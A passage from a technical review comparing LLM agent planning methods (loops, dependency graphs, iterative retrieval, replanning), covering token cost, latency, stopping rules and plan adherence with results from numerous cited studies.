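Caching does not make output cheaper. Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for new input on its current models. On Claude Fable 5.2, an output token costs 200 times as much as a cached input token. Output therefore accounts for the largest share of the cost when prompts are short or the model reasons at length before it acts.

In the ten-step example, suppose each 500-token step consists of 200 tokens of thinking, a 50-token tool call and a 250-token result. The loop generates 2,500 tokens, which cost as much as 12,500 input tokens and more than all of the loop's cached input at Gemini's prices. If a planner needs only 200 tokens of thinking for the whole plan, it generates 700 tokens, including the ten calls. If a solver adds 250, the total is 950 tokens, which cost as much as 4,750 input tokens. The difference in output cost is now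 much larger than the difference in input cost.

However, a planner may have to think about every step at the start. If it spends 200 tokens on each of the ten steps, it generates as many tokens as the loop, and the solver's output brings the total above the loop's. A loop wastes tokens when the model works out the same plan again in every round, but it may save them when an early result makes later steps easy or unnecessary.

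Long reasoning can also add to input costs. Recent Claude models keep earlier thinking in the conversation by default, and Anthropic counts it as input when a later round reads it from the cache. In the formula, more thinking per round means a larger d.

### Delay and parallel execution

The price of a loop's input can fall close to that of a single-pass plan while the loop remains slow, because each round has to wait for the one before. Let m be the time for an ordinary model call, p the time to write a full plan, t the time for a tool call and D the depth of the task, meaning the longest chain of dependent calls. If each arrangement ends with a model call that writes the answer, the total times are:

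- Loop with one tool call per round: k(m + t) + m
- Loop with parallel tool calls: D(m + t) + m
- Dependency graph: p + Dt + m

Suppose an ordinary model call takes two seconds, a tool call takes one, and writing a ten-step plan takes six. If the ten tool calls form three layers, the ordinary loop takes 32 seconds and the graph takes 11. The loop with parallel calls also takes 11 seconds, because its three short planning calls take as long as the graph's one long call. If every call depends on the previous one, both loops take 32 seconds and the graph takes 18. A graph therefore saves time even when nothing can run in parallel, if the model writes the whole plan faster than it makes ten separate decisions.

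Slow tools reduce this advantage, as the Lumos timings suggest. Caching does little to reduce delay. Lumer and colleagues found that each model's best caching method cut the wait for the first output token by 6% to 31%, but caching does not speed up the remaining tokens or the tools. Caching the full conversation made GPT-4o about 9% slower to start.

### KAIJU's comparison with ReAct

Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, timed a dependency graph against a ReAct agent that could make parallel tool calls. Their system runs a planned graph much as LLMCompiler does, but a model also checks the results during the run and can add new steps. The three versions differ in how often the model checks: after each layer of the graph in Reflect, after a set number of calls in nReflect and after every call in Orchestrator.

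The test used ten queries at each of four levels of difficulty and ran each query once with each method. The most difficult queries required current astronomical data and several calculations. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Queries | Reflect | nReflect | Orchestrator | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 4.6 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| Targeted | 14.9 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 11.3 |
| Complex | 18.9 | 9.5 | 33.5 | 28.9 |
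| Computational | 30.7 | 25.2 | 45.5 | 43.7 |

ReAct was fastest on simple queries, where writing a plan adds time and there is little to run in parallel. nReflect became faster than ReAct on targeted queries, and Reflect did on complex ones, but Orchestrator was slower than ReAct at every level. Orchestrator has the same kind of graph as nReflect and Reflect, so the graph alone does not explain their speed. Orchestrator uses a model to read every result, as a loop does, and it ran two to four times as many tool operations as the other versions.

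The agents used different models, although Guerin and Guerin describe the method of running tools as the only variable. GPT-4.1 made every call in ReAct, while the graph versions used GPT-4.1 for planning and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini for checking. The planner also read one-line tool descriptions of about 30 tokens each instead of full descriptions of about 200. Guerin and Guerin argue that a loop cannot easily divide the work this way, which may be true, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the speed came from the smaller model. The gap on complex queries is large enough to take seriously, but the exact point at which a graph becomes faster is much less certain, because each level had only ten queries and each query was run once.

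All the graph versions completed the ten computational queries. ReAct completed eight and returned empty answers to the other two after using up its 15 rounds. Guerin and Guerin also tested Reflect and ReAct on 127 text questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Reflect averaged 10.7 seconds and got 20 right, while ReAct averaged 17.0 seconds and got 16 right. A gap of four questions is too small to establish a difference in accuracy, and both scores are low for a test of this kind.

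### Cost per solved task

An agent that gives up early looks cheap if a comparison counts only cost per run. Weinberger and Hozez use a better measure, the cost per successful execution:

- Cost per solved task = total cost of all runs / number of successful runs

The cost per solved task equals the average cost of a run divided by the success rate. Suppose a single-pass agent costs $0.10 per run and solves 50% of its tasks, while a loop costs $0.15 and solves 80%. The loop costs 50% more per run but slightly less per solved task, about $0.19 instead of $0.20. On this measure, a more expensive method is worth using if it raises the success rate by a larger factor than it raises the cost. The same calculation works for time. On GAIA, Reflect took about 68 seconds per correct answer and ReAct about 135. On HotpotQA, Lumos's loop took about 22 seconds per correct answer and its single-pass agent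 about 14, so the loop's higher accuracy did not make up for its slower speed.

The total cost has to include failed runs, which are often the longest. Bai and colleagues compared 230 tasks that all eight models solved with 100 that none solved. The models generally used more tokens on the unsolved tasks. The increase was under half a million tokens per task for GPT-5 but about two million for Kimi-K2. Averaging only successful runs would hide this difference. It would also favour loops over single-pass plans, because a failing loop can keep trying until it reaches a limit, while a single-pass plan has a fixed number of steps.

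Replanning calls also count toward the total. If the plan in the ten-step example fails after five steps, a new planning call takes the fixed prompt and five steps of history as input, or 5,500 tokens. That raises the pair's input from 11,000 to 16,500, more than the cached loop's 12,000. If the provider still has the original planning prompt in its cache, the new call costs the equivalent of 2,800 tokens and the total is 13,800. Otani and colleagues found that full plans with replanning used two to three times fewer tokens than a loop, but token counts don't include cache discounts, so the difference in money could be smaller.

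Some tools and helpers are language models. *ReWOO* includes their tokens in its totals, but an agent's main log may leave them out. Vartziotis and colleagues found that Claude Code's main records included only the last internal call of each subagent (a separate copy of the model that handles part of the task), which undercounted the subagents' tokens by a factor of ten. A researcher who relied on those records would greatly underestimate the tokens used by a planner that hands its steps to subagents.

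Cost also depends on chance and on the harness, the software around the model. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a comparison in which the cost of an accepted software feature varied about 2.5-fold between harnesses, with the same model, feature and review process. A comparison of planning methods therefore needs to use the same harness for each method. It also needs repeated runs, since Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs on the same task typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

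Cost comparisons also need an independent check that each agent completed the task. Guerin and Guerin asked both agents for the current distance from the Moon to the Sun in parsecs. ReAct's only search hit a rate limit, so it answered from memory in 3.6 seconds. The graph agent ran two searches and took 6.1 seconds. The two answers were similar, but only the graph agent had looked up current data. A benchmark that scores only the final number would rate ReAct as faster without registering that it had abandoned its search.

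## Following retrieved knowledge, and how many search rounds are enough

Lumos's loop did better than its single-pass agent on HotpotQA partly because its planner could put a retrieved name, such as Shirley Temple, into the second subgoal. Researchers have since tested search loops on harder questions, with stronger models and with different limits on the number of rounds.

### How a result changes the next search

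The simplest change is to search for a name that the last search found. *Beyond Static Retrieval* (Guo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question that asks for the street intersection at the former home of a wooden roller coaster now at Six Flags Great America in Illinois. The first search finds that the coaster, Little Dipper, came from Kiddieland Amusement Park, which the question never mentions. An agent that searched only once found nothing about the park's location, while an agent in a loop found that it was at North Avenue and First Avenue. A plan written in advance with a placeholder for the park's name could also have worked, because the next step is to locate the park whatever its name is.

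An agent can also look for what is still missing. In *FAIR-RAG* (Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025), a model turns the question into a checklist of facts, marks the ones that the retrieved passages support, and writes new queries for the rest. Suppose the question asks where the lead scientist who broke the Enigma code was buried. Once the passages confirm that this was Alan Turing, only the burial place remains on the list, so the agent searches for that. A plan with placeholders could also handle this example. The checklist is more useful when a search returns only part of what the agent expected, because the missing part may differ on each run.

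Dropping a wrong candidate is harder to plan in advance. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) describes a research agent that follows several possible answers in separate branches. A model then checks each candidate against every condition in the question, records why it rejected the weaker ones, and either answers or writes hints for another round of searching. A placeholder can't replace this step because a model has to judge the evidence to determine which branch is worth continuing.

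Carrying a result forward can also trap the search. Many retrievers turn text into vectors (lists of numbers) and return the items whose vectors are closest to the query's. If the agent adds the evidence it has found to its query, the next search tends to return more about the same subject. O and Lee (2026), in *Subtraction Gets You More*, call this semantic anchoring. In their example, the agent still needs a picture of Bolton Wanderers' emblem, but adding a table about the Lancashire Senior Cup to the query brings back more material about the cup. Their method removes some of what the query shares with the evidence. Let q be the query's vector, h a summary of the evidence so far and g a learned number between 0 and 1:

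- New query: q − g · (q·h / |h|²) · h

With g = 0 the query stays the same, and with g = 1 it loses everything it shares with h. Subtraction worked better for combining different kinds of evidence, while addition worked better for collecting more about one subject. O and Lee therefore trained a small model to choose between them for each question.

### Eleven models on chemistry questions

The most detailed test of a search loop is by Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means giving a model retrieved text to answer from. They used 1,186 chemistry questions with short answers, each of which needs a chain of one to four facts. Eleven models, counting Claude 3.7 Sonnet once with extended reasoning and once without, answered the questions under three conditions:

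- No passages: the model relies on what it remembers.
- Correct passages: the model gets, all at once, the exact paragraphs from which the question was built.
- Loop: the model finds its own evidence in up to five searches.

In the loop, the first search uses the original question and returns ten passages. The model then writes a partial answer and either finishes or writes a query for the next fact. In later rounds it reads ten new passages and up to two from each earlier search. GPT-5-mini judged the answers, treating different names for the same chemical as equal.

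| Model | Trained to reason? | No passages | Correct passages | Loop | Loop's gain over correct passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 32.3 | 56.3 | 82.0 | +25.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 25.1 | 53.5 | 70.4 | +16.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | no | 37.5 | 68.1 | 84.5 | +16.4 |
| Mistral Large | no | 32.3 | 72.6 | 75.3 | +2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | yes | 40.0 | 73.9 | 87.7 | +13.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended reasoning | yes | 39.8 | 73.3 | 86.1 | +12.8 |
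| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 41.3 | 73.9 | 84.4 | +10.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | yes | 39.0 | 72.5 | 82.3 | +9.8 |
| GPT-5 | yes | 45.1 | 71.7 | 80.9 | +9.2 |
| GLM 4.6 | yes | 35.5 | 72.5 | 78.7 | +6.2 |
| Grok 4 Fast | yes | 40.9 | 72.3 | 77.7 | +5.4 |

Every model did better with the loop than with the correct passages. The average gain was 15.4 points for the four models without reasoning training and 9.7 for the other seven. The loop also left far fewer questions that none of the eleven models could answer.

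| Facts needed | No passages | Correct passages | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 93 | 21 | 4 |
| 3 | 85 | 15 | 4 |
| 4 | 102 | 29 | 13 |
| Total | 356 | 73 | 21 |

The averages hide some losses. Mistral Large solved 13.8% of all questions in the loop but in neither of the other two conditions. Its net gain over reading the correct passages was only 2.7 points, so in the loop it must have failed about 11% of the questions that it solved when reading those passages. On average, models also failed in the loop on 6.7% of the questions they had answered correctly from memory, ranging from 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 14.1% for Mistral Large.

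### Adaptation, computation or smaller portions of text

Surprisingly, an agent can do better when it has to find evidence than when it is given the right evidence. The two main reasons Astaraki and colleagues give are that each search fits what the model has worked out so far, and that the model only has to deal with a small amount of useful text at a time. They compare this to the limits of human working memory.

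A third possibility is that the loop just gives the model more chance to think. GPT-4o wrote an average of 449 output tokens in the loop, but only 10 when given the correct passages, little more than the answer itself. To test this possibility, the researchers gave three models the correct passages again, all at once, and told them to reason step by step.

| Model | Correct passages | Correct passages with reasoning | Loop | Share of the gap closed by reasoning |
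|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 78.1 | 82.0 | 85% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.1 | 81.5 | 84.5 | 81% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended reasoning | 73.3 | 83.2 | 86.1 | 78% |

Most of the loop's advantage therefore came from extra computation. The loop still leads in all three comparisons, by 3 to 4 points (34 to 46 questions). If the runs were independent samples, the margin of error would be about 3 points, so each lead is borderline by itself. Longer output doesn't fully explain these leads, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning wrote more when it reasoned over the correct passages (910 tokens) than in the loop (715), but still scored lower.

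The explanation about small portions of text fits the experiment badly. The correct passages average 188 tokens each, so even a four-fact question comes with only about 750 tokens. The loop splits its sources into passages of 220 words and reads ten of them in the first round, which is up to 2,200 words. By the last round it reads about 18. The model in the loop therefore had several times as much text to read, much of it irrelevant. The researchers also found that accuracy with the correct passages fell only slightly as the passages got longer, and that the questions only the loop could solve had passages about as long as the rest.

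Adaptive searching is therefore a plausible cause of the last 3 or 4 points, but the loop could also read passages outside the supplied set, and some of these may have stated a fact more clearly. The researchers could have separated the two causes by giving a model all the loop's passages at once, or by supplying the correct passages one at a time, but they tested neither.

Adaptive searching still matters in practice, because a deployed agent isn't given the correct passages, and a single search for the original question would often miss some of them. The most important result here may be that the loop found enough evidence to match the ideal set. But for choosing between planning methods, the study omits the most relevant comparison, a complete plan of searches with placeholders, which Otani and colleagues did test on HotpotQA.

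### Why the chemistry loop still failed

The dataset records the chain of facts behind each question, so Astaraki and colleagues used a model to compare every run with the chain it should have followed. The accuracies below cover only the questions that each model could not answer from memory.

| What happened in the run | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Found something on every required fact | 77.9% |
| Never found at least one required fact | 49.2% |
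| Did not fixate on a similar but wrong chemical | 84.8% |
| Fixated on one | 30.9% |
| Stopped at the right time | 74.2% |
| Stopped too late | 73.2% |
| Stopped too early | 61.5% |

On average, 16% of runs missed a required fact, and the researchers report that the missing fact was especially likely to be at the end of the chain. Such a run can still reach the right answer. In one case, the agent found evidence for the first and last facts but nothing on the compound that connected them, and it correctly answered "a coordination polymer" from memory. A user could not have confirmed that answer from the sources.

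Fixation affected between 11% and 24% of questions, depending on the model. One question was which class of ligands (molecules that bind to a metal atom) appears alongside another, indirectly described class. The first search returned a sentence that named both classes. The agent's later queries were about the described class, phosphines, and it answered phosphines instead of the other class, N-heterocyclic carbenes. It would probably have done better to stop after the first search. However, the 54-point difference in the table exaggerates the harm from fixation, because hard questions are more likely to lead to both fixation and a wrong answer.

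GPT-5 often stopped searching too early. On questions it had failed when given the correct passages, it got about 64% right when it stopped after one search, compared with about 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 stopped after one search about as often on questions that needed four facts as on those that needed one, while Sonnet 4.5 mostly kept searching when a question needed a long chain of facts.

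The most common failure was giving a wrong answer when the retrieved text contained the correct final entity. This happened in 87.3% of wrong answers, with the model picking another entity, merging two or answering too vaguely. For instance, one agent answered "actinide chemistry" after retrieving a sentence that gave the right field, uranium chemistry. Failures of this kind in runs that had found every required fact, and so did not need another search, made up 58.6% of all errors.

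The study also offers weak evidence that agents abandon bad hypotheses. At the second search, GPT-4o's query left out the key chemical from its previous partial answer 47.2% of the time, and the rate fell in later rounds for every model. Astaraki and colleagues interpret this as self-correction followed by commitment to a better path, but they introduced the same measure as a sign of lost working memory. To tell the two apart, they would need to show whether runs that dropped the chemical ended with the right answer more often, which they don't report.

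### From one round to four in FAIR-RAG

Aghajani Asl and colleagues measured the effect of extra rounds by running their agent with a limit of one, two, three or four rounds. In each round, the agent writes up to four queries, retrieves five passages for each, removes the irrelevant ones and checks the rest against the list. It stops early if the list is complete. The runs used Llama 3 8B, a small model, on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and TriviaQA. The first three tests consist of multi-hop questions, while most TriviaQA questions need only one fact.

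A model ranked the four answers to each question from 1 (best) to 4. In a separate test, another model judged whether each answer was correct.

| Test | Measure | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | average rank | 2.73 | 2.23 | 2.38 | 2.66 |
| | correct | 62.8% | 68.9% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | average rank | 3.08 | 2.31 | 2.18 | 2.43 |
| | correct | 41.4% | 45.8% | 45.0% | 48.6% |
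| MuSiQue | average rank | 2.89 | 2.20 | 2.28 | 2.63 |
| | correct | 41.8% | 46.5% | 47.4% | 47.5% |
| TriviaQA | average rank | 1.83 | 2.08 | 2.70 | 3.39 |
| | correct | 82.1% | 83.7% | 83.9% | 83.7% |

Measured by rank, two or three rounds were best on the multi-hop tests. A fourth round lowered quality on those tests, and every extra round did so on TriviaQA. Aghajani Asl and colleagues conclude that late rounds add noise, and they set the agent's limit at three. But the share of correct answers was highest with four rounds on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and it rose slightly with the second round on TriviaQA.

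The ranks are probably misleading, because many of the answers came from identical procedures. The published algorithm implies three more model calls for each extra round. On TriviaQA, raising the limit from three rounds to four added only 0.49 calls per question, so only about one question in six had a fourth round. Even if that round had turned the best answer into the worst every time, the average ranks would differ by about 0.5, but they differ by 0.69. The judge must often have ranked the four-round answer lower even when the agent had followed the same procedure, perhaps because of the order of the answers.

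There is therefore poor evidence that a fourth round does harm, but good evidence that returns diminish. On HotpotQA, the second round used about 4,500 extra tokens per question and raised accuracy by 6.1 points, which is roughly 75,000 tokens for each additional correct answer. The third round used about 2,900 more and raised accuracy by 0.8 points, which is roughly 370,000 tokens for each. The fourth used another 3,000 and did not raise accuracy.

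### Which questions benefit from a second round

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in GraphRAG systems, which organise documents by the people, places and things they mention and the relations between them. They added several kinds of loop to four such systems. The table shows the percentage of exactly matching answers before and after they added two rounds of IRCoT, a 2022 method that alternates between reasoning and searching.

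| System | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG2 | 58.1 → 59.5 | 60.7 → 66.8 | 35.5 → 40.3 |
| RAPTOR | 56.3 → 58.0 | 51.1 → 59.9 | 29.6 → 35.5 |
| GFM-RAG | 54.6 → 56.2 | 67.2 → 69.7 | 27.9 → 32.0 |
| GraphRAG | 55.2 → 58.1 | 50.6 → 64.5 | 27.6 → 36.2 |

The gains were largest on bridge questions, such as the one about Little Dipper, where the agent has to find an unnamed link. Scores on simple comparison questions rose little and sometimes fell slightly, probably because such questions already contain both search terms. On PopQA, a set of one-fact questions, HippoRAG2 scored 56.0 without a loop and 56.2 to 56.6 with the four existing loop methods, on a measure that gives credit for partly matching answers.

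A second round improved results substantially, but later rounds added little, partly because the retriever had often already found the right documents but ranked them too low. In one test, about 95% of the right documents were in HippoRAG2's first 100 results, but only 74% were in the first five. The loop raised the share in the first five to 79%. Giving the model a longer list didn't help, because the extra documents were mostly irrelevant.

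Better ranking can replace some of the searching. Guo and colleagues' method writes two different queries per round and, at the end, has a model move the linking documents to the top. With RAPTOR on MuSiQue, the paired queries alone raised exact matches from 29.6% to 36.6%, reordering alone raised them to 38.8%, and using both raised them to 39.9%.

### Searching for answers that do not exist

All these tests use questions that have answers. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 1,188 questions, half of which have no definite answer. Some ask about the future, some rest on a false premise (how many eggs tigers lay), and some are ambiguous (the capital of Georgia, which could be the country or the US state). For these, the right response is to decline, point out the problem or ask what the user means.

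The researchers measured cost much like cost per solved task, but counted a correctly declined question as a success:

- Cost per correct response = (output tokens + 0.25 × input tokens + 500 × searches) / correct responses

In one experiment, OpenAI's o4-mini was allowed to make between 0 and 19 searches. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply with the first search and levelled off at around seven. As the number of searches increased, the model got steadily worse at declining unanswerable questions, and the cost per correct response kept rising.

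Across nine models, allowing searches raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered the rate at which models correctly declined to answer from 54.7% to 47.7%. The changes of 24.0% and 12.8% that Xie and colleagues report are relative. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for most of the drop in correct refusals, and the average drop for the other eight was only about 2.5 points. The rise in cost is better supported, since the average cost per correct response doubled and cost rose for every model.

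Search agents have trouble declining unanswerable questions partly because few documents state that something is unknown. Of the documents retrieved for such questions, 13% to 22% indicated that the question had no answer, so an agent that finds nothing can easily conclude that it hasn't searched enough. Poor sources make this worse. When the researchers replaced Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web text, the cost per correct response rose 3.6-fold, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 1.3 points.

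Changes to the prompt helped a good deal. The averages below are for six models.

| Prompt | Answerable questions correct | Unanswerable questions correctly declined | Cost per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Says that declining is allowed | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Gives examples of declining | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Asks first whether the question has an answer | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |

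Adding one instruction cut the cost by about a quarter and raised the rate of correctly declining unanswerable questions by 10 points, but lowered the score on answerable questions by 1.5 points. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many unanswerable questions an agent gets. Half the questions in this test were unanswerable, and the share in ordinary use may be much smaller.

### Rules for stopping

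To stop at the right time, a model has to predict whether another search would be worthwhile, and it is often wrong. In *FAIR-RAG*, the check for sufficient evidence was right 72% of the time on HotpotQA, 82% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 83% on MuSiQue, but only 54% on TriviaQA, which is close to chance. In a sample of 200 wrong answers from all four tests, Aghajani Asl and colleagues attributed 24.5% to errors in this check, including cases where it ended the search too soon.

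In the chemistry study, stopping too early was associated with a 13-point drop in accuracy, while stopping too late was associated with only a one-point drop and wasted tokens. When a question has an answer, an unsure agent should therefore lean towards one more search. An extra search is riskier when the question is unanswerable, because it may turn up something that looks like an answer.

Most systems combine the model's judgement with a fixed limit. *SearchArt* (2026), which trains agents for long research tasks, sets a minimum number of rounds to keep an agent like GPT-5 from answering after one search, and a maximum to prevent endless searching.

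Limits from different studies are not directly comparable because the number of searches per round varies. Three rounds in FAIR-RAG can include up to twelve queries. The chemistry agent made one search per round and had a limit of five. o4-mini levelled off at about seven searches. For multi-hop questions, two or three rounds with several queries each seem to get most of the benefit. A question that needs only one fact rarely needs a second round unless the first search fails.

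### Outlines that change during research

An agent writing a long report cannot decide when to stop searching by whether it has found a single missing fact. Its plan is usually an outline, and it may learn from its reading that a section is unnecessary or that an important one is missing. In *WebWeaver*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2025) describe two common approaches that fix the outline early. Some agents write it before searching, using knowledge that may be out of date. Others search first, then write the outline once and do not revise it.

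WebWeaver's planner can search, write or revise the outline, or finish. It attaches citations to each section of the outline, and a separate writer later retrieves only the evidence cited for the section it is writing. With Claude Sonnet 4, the planner ran about 16 rounds of searches per report, saved over 100 pages and revised the outline about twice. The planner thus reads results after every search but changes its overall plan only about once every seven searches.

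To measure the benefit of revising, Li and colleagues took outlines that had gone through three rounds and had the writer produce a report from each version. On DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks, a model's rating of the outlines rose from 81.9 to 92.3 over the three rounds. The finished reports improved much less, from 48.9 to 50.8 for comprehensiveness and from 46.3 to 48.4 for insight.

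Even that difference may not come from revision, because the agent kept searching between versions and the later outlines also drew on more evidence. Li and colleagues did not run the fairer test of giving the same evidence to an agent with a fixed outline. They also used only tasks on which the planner had chosen to work through three rounds, and revision may help most on those tasks.

Later systems try to control how the outline changes. *Mind2Report* (2026), which is about commercial reports, assigns a search agent to each part of the outline and checks the evidence it finds. If a check fails, the agent writes more queries until all the checks pass or it reaches a search limit. As an agent keeps revising an outline to add what it finds, the outline collects redundant branches and misplaced sections, and covers some topics in far more detail than others. *ScaffoldAgent* (2026) addresses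 this by having a model write a trial report from the current outline, then using the quality of the report's text and citations to decide how to change the outline next.

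## Tasks where the agent must explore

A research agent can send its search engine any query before it has read anything. An agent working on a website, in a home or in a customer-service conversation is more restricted, because what it can usefully do next depends on what it has already found. A web page offers only its own links, buttons and menus. A household robot can't pick up a mug until it knows where the mug is. A customer-service agent may have to ask which order the customer wants to cancel, then look up the order number.

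*ReWOO* gives the example of an agent that has to find a vase in a home. Because the planner doesn't know where the vase is, the plan has to list every place it might be. As with the key in 20 containers, a short program that stops when it finds the vase would avoid most of the wasted steps. But the program needs a list of places to search, and the planner can't write the full list at the start if the agent has to open a door to discover another room.

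Web planners have a similar problem. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) warn their planner not to invent page contents. Their example of a bad plan for finding the cheapest red T-shirt selects "Nike Red T-Shirt 330", a product the planner made up. The good plan searches for red T-shirts, filters by price and selects the top result. "The top result" works like a placeholder, but the plan still assumes that the shop has a price filter. Another of their plans, for finding a men's winter coat on clearance, says to use a winter filter "if available" and to loosen the filters if nothing qualifies. These conditions are branches written in ordinary language, and the executor has to choose between them.

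### Web plans before and after exploration

Aghzal and colleagues tested a web agent that can plan again after exploring a site. They used 104 tasks on live websites, with GPT-5 nano as the main model. A planner wrote the subgoals, and an executor read each page and chose the clicks. A model then checked whether the agent had achieved each subgoal. If the agent kept failing a subgoal, the planner could, once per task, read the history and either continue from the last completed subgoal or start again.

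The planner wrote its plans either in ordinary language or in PDDL, a formal language for specifying what each action requires and changes. The researchers then had a model compare these plans with human plans, which they had based on experts' notes about the essential stages of each task.

| Percentage of steps | Ordinary language, first plan | Ordinary language, after replanning | PDDL, first plan | PDDL, after replanning |
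|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human steps matched exactly | 60.6 | 56.1 | 67.7 | 59.0 |
| Human steps split into several | 29.5 | 33.8 | 22.7 | 19.6 |
| Human steps missing | 4.2 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 14.5 |
| Agent's steps with no human counterpart | 29.4 | 35.0 | 15.4 | 15.4 |

Exact agreement with the human plans fell for both kinds of plan, but the agents completed a larger share of their subgoals and more of the tasks. Both can happen because a plan can become easier to carry out on a particular website while looking less like the human plan. The human plans averaged only about three steps and left out most details of how to use the site. If an agent finds that a menu doesn't work and plans to use the search box instead, that step has no counterpart in the human plan, so agreement falls, but the agent may now be able to finish the task. Aghzal and colleagues also conclude that exploring first leads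 to plans that are easier to execute.

Some of the fall in agreement may come from the way replanning works. When the planner judges the old plan worth saving, its instructions require it to list only the remaining steps. If the comparison used this shorter list, any step in the human plan that the agent had already completed would count as missing. That could explain much of the rise in missing steps for PDDL, from 2.2% to 14.5%.

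The rise in completed subgoals has more than one possible cause. A planner can raise the completion rate by splitting a hard subgoal into several easy ones, although this wouldn't explain the rise in completed tasks. Replanning also gives the agent a second attempt, and the study didn't compare this with retrying the old plan. The checks are also imperfect, since people agreed with the model's assessment on 41 of 50 sampled subgoals.

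Better plans are of limited help if the executor can't use the site. Even with the human plans, GPT-5 nano succeeded on only 36.4% of tasks, and about a third of its actions changed nothing on the page. In one run, it had to find deals at a Six Flags amusement park. It tried to select the park from a menu and got an error, then twice opened the menu and tried again. It had the observation it needed to change its approach but kept repeating the action. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest share of actions with no effect, 41.2%, and gained very little from replanning, perhaps because it discovered less in its first attempts.

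In *Plan-and-Act*, Erdogan and colleagues also found that making a new plan after every step raised the success rate on websites by about 10 percentage points, though extra training may account for some of that gain. Neither study tested replanning every few steps, as researchers have done in games.

### When agents depart from their own plans

An agent may write a complete plan and then not follow it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) gave an ordinary ReAct agent a plan it had written itself, using the same model, and checked whether its actions included every checkable step in the planned order. Extra actions between steps did not count against it.

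| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| WebArena (websites) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |

Agents departed from longer plans more often. On ALFWorld, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven.

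Departing from a plan can be sensible when the plan contains guesses. In one household run, the agent had to heat a tomato and had planned one route in case it was in the fridge and another in case it was on a countertop. It opened the fridge, then went to a countertop and took the tomato from there. Carrying out every step of both routes would have made no sense. The measure is also rough, since two people who judged the same 100 household runs agreed on only 71. The automatic checker agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other.

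Oota and colleagues also built four executors, each of which enforces a different kind of plan. The fixed-plan executor follows the original steps, and the revised-plan executor can change the remaining steps after each step it takes. The hierarchical executor divides the task into subgoals and gives them to worker agents. The search executor runs up to four alternative plans, each from a fresh start, and a model then picks the best run without information about which runs succeeded. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

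| Test and model | ReAct | ReAct with a plan | Fixed plan | Revised plan | Hierarchical | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek | 44.0 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 63.3 | 84.0 | 91.8 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 53.5 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 66.2 | 71.4 | 79.6 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 11.2 | 15.3 | 51.5 | 55.0 | 60.0 | 49.5 |
| WebArena, DeepSeek | 45.5 | 47.2 | 37.2 | 38.9 | 53.7 | 58.0 |
| WebArena, Qwen | 33.2 | 33.8 | 36.4 | 31.5 | 39.5 | 57.7 |
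| WebArena, Gemma | 31.8 | 30.4 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.8 | 30.6 |

Revising the plan instead of keeping it fixed helped all three models in the simulated homes, by 3.5 to 11.2 percentage points. On WebArena it helped Gemma by 7.4 points and DeepSeek by 1.7, but Qwen did 4.9 points worse. These agents had no special training in replanning, which may be one reason the gains on websites were less consistent than in *Plan-and-Act*.

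Gemma completed 11.2% of household tasks with ReAct and 51.5% with a fixed plan, even though the ReAct agent could adapt its actions to everything it saw. It seems more likely that the ReAct setup suited Gemma badly than that planning ahead raises the completion rate by 40 points in an unfamiliar house.

A plan's apparent quality is also a poor predictor of whether it will work. Another model rated each ALFWorld plan from 0 to 3 after reading only the goal, the tools and the plan. DeepSeek's plans for ReAct averaged 2.84 and led to success on 48% of tasks, while its search plans averaged 2.53 and led to success on about 91%. Within each method, the correlation between a plan's rating and its success was never above 0.18. The rating model could assess a plan's logic, but it had no information about where objects were, such as whether the tomato was in the fridge.

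### Whether more computation leads to more success

The search executor scored highest in four of the six comparisons, but it also did much more work, running about three plans per task. To see how much of its advantage came from the extra attempts, Oota and colleagues ran ReAct three times per task and had the same kind of judge choose among the results.

| Test and model | One ReAct run | Three runs, judge picks | Three runs, any success counts | Search |
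|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek | 44.0 | 52.6 | 60.0 | 91.8 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 53.5 | 66.4 | 75.8 | 79.6 |
| WebArena, DeepSeek | 45.5 | 45.2 | 59.4 | 58.0 |
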